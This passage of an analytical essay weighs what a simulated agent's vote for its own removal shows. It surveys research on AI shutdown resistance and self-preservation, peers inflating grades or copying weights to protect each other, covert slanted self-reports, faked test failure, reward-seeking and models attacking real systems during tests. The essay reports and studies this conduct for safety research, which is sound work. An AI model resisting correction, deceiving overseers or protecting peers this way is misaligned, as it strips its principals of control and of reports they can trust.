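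Later work attributed much of this to the prompts. According to the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a Google DeepMind team found in March 2026 that such results came largely from wording that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without that wording, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The team added that businesses almost never write prompts like this. *SchemeArena* (2026) stress-tested five agents and similarly found that adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all of them, though they schemed to some extent without one.

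The rate is lower under more ordinary working conditions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In some tasks the shortcut kept the agent or its work running past a planned shutdown, and in others it let the agent take money or computing power. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases.

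Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one condition at a time to see what drove the rule-breaking. Telling the agent that success was critical, or adding that its existence was at stake, made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Models seem to break rules mostly when they have no permitted way to complete the task. This somewhat supports giving an agent facing removal a legitimate way to object, although none of the seven tasks involved a vote.

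### Orders that a model can check

A model may have good reason to ignore a shutdown message, because the message could be fake. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave models a way to check a digital signature on each request. They took 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions of developers working with an AI, and inserted a shutdown request at one of ten positions. The six kinds of request included a plain instruction to stop and a notice that the task had been cancelled. They tested seven models on every combination, for a total of 63,000 tests.

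Models failed to comply in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8% on the other benchmark and 1.4% in the developer sessions. In an earlier set of runs, the researchers sent the same requests without a signature. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and search results that the models read while working. The right response to these fake requests was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

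| Model | Did not stop, request could be verified | Did not stop, no way to verify | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

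Without signatures, models mostly either stopped for impostors or ignored genuine requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everyone, including impostors, while Qwen ignored every impostor and almost half the genuine requests. Fable 5 obeyed every request it could verify and stopped for only one fake, which is close to what a principal should want, even though it looks disobedient in the middle column.

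The result of a removal vote usually reaches an agent as an unsigned message from its peers. If a group wants agents to respect its decisions, someone the agents trust should sign the result. Otherwise, a rival could remove an agent like Gemini 3.1 Pro by announcing a vote that never took place.

In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. The most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task came first. In one benchmark run, Kimi K3 verified a request and still asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. These numbers are small, but they suggest that unfinished work still affects how some models respond to a clear order.

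### Decisions left to the model

Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to a vote. In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated user brings the agent a problem. The agent investigates and learns that the right step would get it shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained, and the user leaves the decision to it. For a hospital pharmacy's agent, for instance, the right step is to report a safety incident about its own faulty dose checks. The researchers had an AI judge rate the agent's behaviour and used fixed rules to check whether the agent had taken the step.

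Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates varied widely even among models from the same company, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61% and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest.

The reported self-preservation rate slightly overstates the problem because it includes agents that objected openly and then complied, which is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues also count it as delay when an agent hands the decision back to the user, as Claude Haiku 5.5 often did, though a cautious principal might welcome that. But in 70% of the self-preservation cases, or about 18% of all runs, the step the principal needed never happened.

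The agents' words matched their actions in only 43% of self-preservation cases. In 35%, the agent promised an action it didn't take, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have acted already. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did better. When they resisted, they mostly argued openly, and the judge found no covert behaviour from either.

The researchers also tested which conditions made self-preservation more likely by changing one at a time in 12 of the scenarios. Three of the results bear on removal votes:

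- **Deletion or restriction.** When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it blocked the outcome halved, from 24% to 12%. For Claude Haiku 5.5 it fell by 39 percentage points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. This is another argument for a pause, since some agents will resist it less.
- **Who carries it out.** When the step would happen unless the agent interfered, agents objected more often but blocked it less often. A group should therefore have someone else carry out the removal, as Emergence World did.
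- **Whether anyone is watching.** Telling the agent that an outside reviewer would read the full log made no significant difference to how often it blocked the outcome.

These results also help show whether models resist shutdown for their own sake or for the task's. Agents gave their own fate as the main reason in 37% of self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons can be false, but the agents' behaviour was consistent with them. Removing the threat of deletion cut the cases in which agents cited their own fate from 10% to 3% of runs, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Ensuring that the work would get done without the agent reduced the cases in which agents cited the task, but not those in which they cited their own fate.

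Some comparisons kept the decision the same and changed only whether the outcome would affect the agent itself. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when it would change nothing. When asked to label conversations for training a lie detector, they passed off deceptive ones as honest in 21% of runs if the detector would monitor them, and in 7% if it would monitor another agent or a person. Ambiguous instructions don't easily explain these differences.

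Agents also protected things other than themselves. They resisted deleting their own memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. They protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves. The clinic example counts as self-preservation here, although a good agent should warn its principal about the notes before deleting them.

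The most worrying findings for removal votes concern agents that assess themselves. When users asked agents to evaluate their own work or recommend whether to keep them, 65% of the self-preservation cases involved covert behaviour, such as a slanted recommendation. Automatic checks of the agents' actions caught only about a quarter of these. A ballot is visible, but an accused agent's account of itself may be slanted in ways the group can't see, so the group should check it against the logs.

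### Judging the same replacement from both sides

An agent that argues against its replacement may be right. To separate good judgement from bias, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace one AI system with another that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. The scores were the same both times, so the model should have given the same answer in both roles.

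| | As successor: "replace" | As successor: "keep the old system" |
|---|---|---|
| **As system in use: "replace"** | Consistent | Argues against itself both times |
| **As system in use: "keep the old system"** | Self-preservation | Consistent |

The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios that fall in the bottom-left cell. It was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning scored 77.7%, GPT-5.2 61.3%, GPT-5.1 20.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also argue against itself 25% of the time, and the models almost never did that.

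The bias was strongest when the successor was only slightly better than the incumbent. Models playing the incumbent invented drawbacks to switching, then dismissed the same drawbacks when they played the successor. The bias persisted even when the incumbent was a known security risk.

A high score could also mean that a model argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it. To test this, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge the same cases as an outsider. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave outsider answers that mostly matched its incumbent answers when the gap was small and its successor answers when the gap was large. It therefore seems to have favored replacement too readily as the successor in close cases and resisted it too much as the incumbent in clear ones. Among the models with the highest rates, the outsider answers differed mainly from the incumbent answers. Arguing for the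 assigned side probably accounts for some of the bias, but not all of it.

The bias also varied with wording. For one version of Qwen3, calling the successor a fine-tuned version of the old model cut the rate from 76.6% to 67.9%, and an instruction to accept replacement cut it to 32.1%. For the reasoning version of the same model, that instruction cut the rate from 33.2% to 3.2%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score is less reassuring in light of a further test with real models and real benchmark results, in which it agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger, including some with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%, although both had stronger results than it did. If models vote as they did here, a "no" from GPT-5.2 or a "yes" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be little evidence of whether the agent should be removed.

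### Protecting a peer

In spring 2026, Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, working with researchers at UC Santa Cruz, reported that models also protect other models. According to Kahn, they tested seven models in a fictional company. One agent had to grade another agent's work or manage the files containing that agent's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the first agent to prevent this, but all seven models sometimes did, by inflating grades, interfering with the shutdown or saving the weights without permission. Some behaved honestly only when they thought people were watching.

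Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal first, which is a reasonable request.

Song told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task, so the DeepMind explanation for blackmail does not apply directly. But the set-up nudged the agent in a different way, by giving it a record of its past work with its peer, summed up in a trust score of up to 9.5 out of 10. In some versions, the prompt also mentioned the relationship. Models protected even uncooperative peers to some extent, but protected trusted ones much more.

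*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication posted on the forum LessWrong, reran the key tests on five of the models. It confirmed that models protect peers, and protect trusted peers more. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The Berkeley team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, so the 99.7% figure may no longer hold.

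The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. Models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so solidarity among AIs is an unlikely explanation. They seem reluctant to seriously harm any colleague, human or AI. That motive is more sympathetic, but it makes their grades just as unreliable.

A peer's presence may also strengthen self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it had information about a peer, and in 1% when it did not. Any agent facing a removal vote has peers, so tests of isolated agents may underestimate how much such an agent will resist removal.

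Mira ran on Gemini 3 Flash, one of the most protective models in the Berkeley study. If Verdict is right that Mira voted to remove Flora as well as itself, that is the opposite of what one would expect from the study. Mira had already ended its relationship with Flora, which may have affected its vote, but nothing published can confirm this.

### What shielding would do to a removal vote

Even a few protective peers can save a faulty agent if removal requires a large majority. In the earlier example, ten peers each recognised a fault 70% of the time and removal needed seven votes. Now suppose the agent is faulty and some of its peers always vote to keep it.

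| Peers who always shield the agent | Chance that the group removes it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 0% |

Two loyal colleagues out of ten would more than halve the chance of removal. The group could ask peers who have worked closely with the accused agent to give evidence without voting, or it could set a lower threshold that only allows a pause.

Agents could also shield peers from the same company. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents vote repeatedly to remove one another until only a few remained. When agents could see which model family each member belonged to, they formed factions by family. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions followed the false labels, and when the researchers hid the labels, the factions disappeared.

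The agents in this game had no good reason to remove any particular peer, so a label may have been the easiest thing to agree on. Real evidence of a fault might outweigh the label. Still, hiding model names from voters is easy, and Del Giudice and colleagues found that groups also decided faster without the names.

Groups of models can also be too quick to remove a peer, since they often believe false accusations. The same group could be reluctant to remove a faulty agent with a long record of cooperation but quick to remove a newcomer that works properly, though no experiment has tested this directly.

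### Tests that include a ballot

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes a lake simulation, a rare case in which agents could vote on their own removal. The five agents wrote laws as short computer programs and passed them by majority vote. Seven of the eight models tested were less willing to approve a law they had written when it would remove them than when it would remove a peer. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own law 85% of the time when it would remove a peer and 3% of the time when it would remove Qwen itself.

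Agents were reluctant to remove anyone by name. Laws that would exile a named member made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed, even though the lake sometimes could not feed everyone. In a controlled test of ballot wording, a law passed 8% of the time when voters saw who would be exiled immediately, and 55% when the same exile would take place only in a later crisis. An "Agent Removal Act" that set out a general procedure would presumably have been much easier to pass in Mira's town than one that named Mira.

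The notes about duty and self-interest mattered much more when the lake could no longer support everyone. On a fixed ballot, agents that read different notes accepted their own exile at rates within 9 percentage points of each other when fish were plentiful, but almost 90 points apart when fish were scarce. Together with the results on replacement, this suggests that most models tend to favour keeping themselves when given a choice, but that one sentence in the prompt can change their vote when there is a serious reason to leave.

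### What nobody has measured

In almost all of these tests, a human or developer orders the shutdown or leaves the decision to the agent, so the tests show little about how an agent would treat a verdict from its peers, whose authority is much less clear. The lake simulation does include a peer vote, but the agents vote on who should go when food runs out, and nobody is accused of a fault. Del Giudice and colleagues did not let agents vote for themselves.

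These experiments also haven't tracked what an agent does after it votes. Biyani and colleagues tested only whether agents obey a request once it arrives, and they point out that an agent could appear fully compliant by manipulating its operator into never sending one. In the lake simulation, the program carried out every law that passed, so a member that voted against its exile had no chance to resist it.

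A better test would accuse an agent of a fault, vary whether the accusation was true, and let the agent see its own logs before voting. The agent would then carry out the result, with its principal available to answer questions. Comparing the votes of sound and faulty agents would show whether a "yes" vote gives any information about whether the agent was actually faulty. Tracking what agents did after the vote would show whether those that voted "no" can be trusted to leave.

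## What a role-played vote can show about a model

Google's Gemini 3 Flash was playing Mira, a character in a simulated town, when Mira voted for its own removal. Actors do things on stage that they would not do at home, so it is unclear how much the vote shows about Gemini. That depends on how a language model relates to the characters it plays.

### How a language model plays a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote. If the text so far describes a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. But the training text also contains many people who fear death and many fictional AIs that fight to survive, so the same model can plead for its life after a different opening. They describe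 this as "role-play all the way down", meaning that the model has no hidden self with its own agenda.

The model makes up its part as it goes, unlike an actor with a script. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Someone asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If they regenerate that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never chosen one.

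Mira may not have settled on anything before it voted either. Akkil and colleagues ran every model at its vendor's default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, so a second draw from the same prompt might have been a "no". At 95% confidence, one "yes" from one draw is compatible with any true rate of "yes" votes from 2.5% to 100%. If someone restored Mira's state, drew the vote 100 times and got 90 "yes" votes, the range would narrow to about 82–95%.

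Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns them into products, and were unsure how well their account would hold afterwards. *Open Character Training* (2025) applies their account to modern assistants, whose makers deliberately train a persona that each conversation then refines. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, go further in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and it continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of rogue AIs in fiction. It seems very unlikely that its training had rewarded that goal, so the model had apparently picked a secret that suited an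 AI in a story.

The Assistant and the other characters a model writes can influence each other. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that after training only on third-person stories, assistants picked up traits from human characters they resembled. The Assistant can also affect other characters. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between an easy probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's sentence. The coin landed on the probability problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Over many variants of this test, the version of the model without later training was close to even. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, so a vote by a character like Mira could carry some trace of Gemini's usual preferences too.

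Marks and colleagues set out several views of what might lie behind a character. Each would make Mira's vote evidence of something different:

| View | What lies behind the character | What Mira's "yes" would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral engine with no aims | Gemini's prediction of what such a character would do |
| Author or narrative | An implied author, or the story itself | Where the story seemed to be heading |
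| Actor | Another humanlike persona, which may distort the part | The character, and perhaps the actor's aims |
| Router | A simple mechanism that picks the persona | Whatever training taught the mechanism to favour |
| Shoggoth | An alien agent using the character as a mask | Possibly aims that nobody could infer from the character |

They are unsure which view is right, but they have some evidence against the strongest form of the last one. Outside the usual chat format, a trained model shows few signs of goals and mostly continues text as an untrained one would. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest.

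### Which "self" the vote ended

Mira's vote deleted a character and left Gemini 3 Flash untouched, so the "yes" is not evidence that Gemini would accept its own retirement.

The character may not have been accepting death. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct would try to preserve. It might be the servers, the process that serves every user, the single running instance, or a saved state that someone could restore later. The character's idea of itself would depend on the material available to it, and Emergence World provided plenty. Each resident's prompt included the name of the model that powered its "brain". Residents' names carried version numbers, such as "Mira v0.01". Article 4 of the constitution allowed agents to "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves". A character built from this could easily see deletion as the end of a version,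 or as a move into the town's records, and Mira's farewell about the "permanent archive" fits that reading. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to equate the vote with a human's decision to die.

### What the prompt invited

Akkil and colleagues print the template the platform used to build every resident's prompt. Much of it is melodramatic. Residents learned, in capitals, that they would die if their energy ran out. They lost energy and influence faster if they only talked or watched. If they felt strongly about someone, they were to show it physically. They had to end every turn by naming their mood. The arson tool's description called it an extreme crime and added "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

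That last line matters most, because it addresses the model as an actor. By the time of the vote Mira had committed 25 arsons, so it fit the tool's description of a character driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. One standard ending for such characters in fiction is to sacrifice themselves after a doomed romance.

Other cues pointed away from a tragic ending. The template gave residents the ultimate goal to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". It listed violence and theft as crimes, and included an instruction to weigh how each proposal would affect them instead of voting for everything. It described scientific exploration as the richest calling in the town, which residents could not pursue after deletion. It did not praise self-sacrifice or mention removal votes.

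Mira's role could support either vote. As behaviour analyst, it was to "run social experiments", set up trust tests and document the results, to predict behaviour well enough to engineer it. Voting for its own deletion could have been one more experiment, although an analyst that expected deletion could not have collected the results. Nobody has published a hypothesis or plan by Mira that would suggest the vote was an experiment.

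Akkil and colleagues conclude that rule-breaking depended on the model, not the role. Their best example is Kade, the risk researcher, which broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when run on Claude and 3.6% when run on Grok. But three residents of the mixed town ran on Gemini, and their rates were 7.8% for Flora, 3.1% for Mira and 0.6% for Anchor. The model alone can't explain a thirteenfold difference between residents that share it. The wording of the roles doesn't explain it either, because Anchor had the lowest rate of the three even though its role recommended "physical confrontations".

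Mira's history is the most likely remaining cause, because the template was only the start of the prompt. The platform added each resident's memories, relationships and "soul", a set of core beliefs that overrode everything else and that residents could edit themselves. After several days, Mira had written much of its own prompt. The paper doesn't print that part, so the cues that mattered most may still be unpublished. The researchers told Live Science (*AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, 2026) that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personality traits. If so, Mira's traits were in the stored text that the vote deleted.

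### Five explanations for a "yes"

On the **story completion** explanation, Gemini wrote the ending that the story seemed to call for. Emotional material may make this more likely. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks at whether odd behaviour comes from a model drifting out of its Assistant persona, and Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations were among the causes of such drift. Residents of the all-Gemini town also kept up elaborate narratives with no basis in the town's records, so Akkil and colleagues labelled the town "shared hallucination".

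In the best test of whether models drift towards dramatic endings, the stories went flat instead. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) froze 40 stories and scripts partway through and had six models play the characters, with nobody directing the plot. Only 7 of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill in which characters avoided irreversible moves and waited. The human-written originals resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories.

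Mira's vote was not typical of how models play characters, because voting for one's own deletion is about as irreversible as a move can be. But waiting was much harder in Emergence World than in the replays, because a resident that stood still ran out of energy, whereas the replays just stopped.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested how much the persona affected the model's choices by asking the model to make each of 3,846 decisions again without it, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories. About three-quarters of the choices made without the persona were still compatible with it. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted, in a way that suited the persona, in only 7% of decisions. Where the persona called for crossing a line, such as by theft or threats, models did so 80% of the time with the persona and 66% of the time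 without it. If Mira was similar, its assigned personality may have mattered less than the fires, the break-up and the proposal in front of it.

Conformity may explain Mira's vote, since other residents had drafted the Act and models often adopt a view their peers share. But the mixed town's residents often disagreed, so Mira was probably not facing a unanimous group. This explanation would be stronger if Mira had seen a long run of "yes" votes before casting its own.

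In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards the model, which may learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what its developers want. Nobody was grading Mira, but a model could carry this habit into a simulation. If it had learned that graders reward AIs for accepting shutdown calmly, it might vote for its own removal for that reason.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect whether a model is trying to please its grader. Such a model normally behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, because graders mostly reward intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another. When they did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety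 training, the later versions sided more with the grader. This makes trying to please the grader a plausible explanation for models in general, but it is not direct evidence about Gemini.

Mira may have misread the Act or misunderstood what its ballot would do. Confusion has led models to cast votes they didn't intend in informal polls by Opper, whose AI Roundtable puts one question to several models. In an elimination game, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned "As Grok" that Claude was a threat, and so voted for its own removal. In another Opper poll, about whose weights to delete, GLM 5 argued for sacrificing itself but mistook itself for Claude Opus 4.6 and voted to delete Claude. It corrected the mistake in the next round.

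Gemini might have **a stable disposition** to endorse its removal whenever certain conditions hold, whatever part it is playing. Some models may have such dispositions. In a third Opper poll, six models each had to choose one of the six for permanent deletion, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose themselves. Both argued that they had no reliable evidence against any other model. Neither claimed to be faulty, so it would have been wrong to read their votes as confessions.

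These polls are weak evidence because each is a single undated transcript with nothing at stake. They do suggest that volunteering can influence other voters. When Grok 4.20 volunteered in the poll about weights, Claude and Qwen switched their votes to Grok and cited its consent. An agent that endorses its own removal early could therefore add more than one vote against itself.

Of the five explanations for Mira's vote, a disposition of Gemini's is probably the least likely, because the all-Gemini town never removed its own Mira and some Gemini models have acted to preserve themselves in tests. A combination of the story so far and the prompt's cues seems more likely, though confusion is also possible.

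### What a diary entry proves

Mira's diary line about preserving "coherence" is the main reason to think the vote was deliberate. The Substack essay *The World that deleted itself* goes much further and presents Mira as having assessed its world and "found the only exit available to it". The essay doesn't mention that other residents voted too.

Residents of Emergence World wrote diary entries with a tool, like any other action, and later read them back as summaries to guide their reasoning, so a diary was not a private record of thoughts. An entry could have helped cause the vote if it was written beforehand, but might only have justified the vote if it was written afterwards, and the published accounts don't give the order.

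The prompt also limited how candid Mira could be in its diary, because it banned any mention of internal tools, inner workings or personality "in your speech or thoughts". If Gemini voted yes because of a cue in its prompt, or because it guessed what the researchers wanted to see, it could easily have read that rule as forbidding it to say so, and the diary would contain an in-character reason whatever the actual cause was.

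Even without such a rule, a model's stated reasoning can differ from what it does. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, then began its answer with "No". They suspect a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple questions of this kind, which did not appear in its reasoning and which the reasoning could not override. In the frozen stories, Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed the characters as the plot went on. How well a character described its own traits did not predict how much its persona changed its choices (the correlations ran from −0.22 to +0.09). One character, whose persona put her own supremacy above moral restraint, affirmed this perfectly in every interview but backed down at a moment that called for force, as did the model without her persona.

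The entry shows well how the character presented its choice, but it is weak evidence of why the model made that choice. Someone with Mira's saved state could test whether the entry affected the vote by removing it, or replacing it with one that argued for staying, and sampling the vote again. If the votes didn't change, the entry was not a cause.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a post about searching for failures in its models, Anthropic warns that this recognition may change how a model behaves. The change can be large, as it was in Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates. Training on documents about the model itself can also lead it to behave differently in tests. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents claiming that it added a certain kind of note to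 its code only during evaluations. The model then added these notes when it could infer that someone was evaluating it.

In the Opper polls, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may both have voted partly because of how their votes would look. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote of a dynamic that the prompt was "designed to exploit", and GPT-5.5 defended its vote for itself as the least self-serving choice.

It is not known whether Gemini suspected that Mira's town was a test. Live news, New York weather and internet access made the town seem connected to the real world, but an instruction that there were "many secrets to uncover" sounds like a game. If Mira's published words never mentioned a test, that would prove little, because there was a ban on discussing inner workings.

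Anthropic cautions that the frequencies it reports are only rough, because it was searching for interesting failures. Emergence AI likewise built temptations into its towns, so how often residents misbehaved there is a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave at a clinic.

### Role-play with real consequences

Role-played behaviour can still cause harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money, that person will not care that it was only playing a part. An agent with access to email or a bank account can do just as much damage while playing a role.

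On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. An assessment it published in September added a fourth. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

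By September, Anthropic had judged its models' behaviour in the cyber incidents misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. This was a change from its view in July, when the models seemed simply to have believed what they were told. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes that earlier view, which was that the events were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

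According to the security company Sophos, the three models in the July disclosure reacted differently to that evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had reached production systems and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it was on the open internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

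Removing the false frame would not have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions when the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

An agent could make the same mistake in a removal vote by playing along with what it thinks is a game while its principal loses real records. It is therefore worth measuring how a model responds to evidence that a supposed game is real. That response probably matters more for safety than how the model votes within a game.

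### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good test would put the same accusation to the same model many times and change four things:

1. **The frame.** The agent is a resident of a dramatic town, a purchasing agent at a clinic, or a model that has been told it is in a test.
2. **The decider.** The decision belongs to peers whom nobody authorised, to a group that the principal authorised, or to the principal, with the vote only advisory.
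3. **The truth of the charge.** Half the accused agents really have the fault, and every voter can read the logs.
4. **Whose removal.** The agent votes on itself, or on a peer facing the same charge and evidence.

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. With 50 votes in each, or 1,800 per model, the rate in any one combination would be uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way, and the overall effect of a true charge would be uncertain by less than 5 points.

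The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Frame | Decider | Truth of the charge | Whose removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story completion | More "yes" votes in the town than at the clinic | Little effect | Little effect once the story treats the agent as guilty | "Yes" for whoever the plot has cast as the villain |
| Conformity | Little effect | Follows the visible majority, authorised or not | Little effect if peers agree | Same for itself and a peer |
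| Pleasing a grader | Biggest change when the agent suspects a test | Favours whichever answer graders seem to reward | Matters mainly if a grader would check | May look selfless: "yes" for itself, "no" for a peer |
| Confusion | Fewer odd votes when the rules are plain | Mistakes about who decides | Little effect | Some votes hit the wrong agent |
| Stable disposition | Same pattern in every frame | May matter | May matter | May matter |

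A stable disposition can produce different votes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by consistent values, which lead to different behaviour in different situations. An agent disposed to obey its principal would vote for its own removal when the clinic wanted it gone, and against it when only the suppliers' agents did. This would count as a disposition if the agent followed its principal's wishes in the town as well as at the clinic.

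Some explanations would need extra checks. To test for conformity, the researchers could hide the running tally in half the runs. To test for confusion, they could ask the agent who it is and what a "yes" would do, using a separate copy so that the questions don't influence the vote. They could also remove the persona at the moment of voting, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did.

Testing for grader-pleasing requires retraining the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper behind the o3 results, explains that changing only the model's beliefs about the grader is not enough, because the model may infer that its users want the same thing. One copy should therefore learn that graders reward accepting removal while developers want agents to object, and another copy should learn the reverse. If the first copy votes yes and the second votes no, the model is following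 the grader. The paper suggests that the method could also measure other traits that evaluation awareness normally obscures.

If a model's weights are open, researchers could give the same transcript to its base model, the version without the later training that produces the Assistant. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines how much of a finished model's behaviour its base model can explain. If the base model also wrote "yes" at this point in the story, the Assistant's training would explain little of the vote.

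*Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, a small project, found that phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro depending on the rest of the prompt. Testing "you will die" or "your character" in only one prompt could therefore be misleading, so each frame should be tested in several versions that combine the cues differently.

A group could use the results to decide how much weight to give a "yes". Suppose that at the clinic, faulty agents voted for their own removal 80% of the time and sound ones 20%. If a group thought an agent had a 30% chance of being faulty, a "yes" from it would raise that estimate to 63%. In the town, the rates might be 60% and 55%, and a "yes" would raise the same estimate only to 32%.

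Emergence AI could run a much cheaper test on Mira itself by restoring its state from just before the vote and having it vote again, with and without the theatrical cues. It may need to do so soon, because Mira ran on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, and nobody outside Google will be able to repeat the vote once Google withdraws that version.
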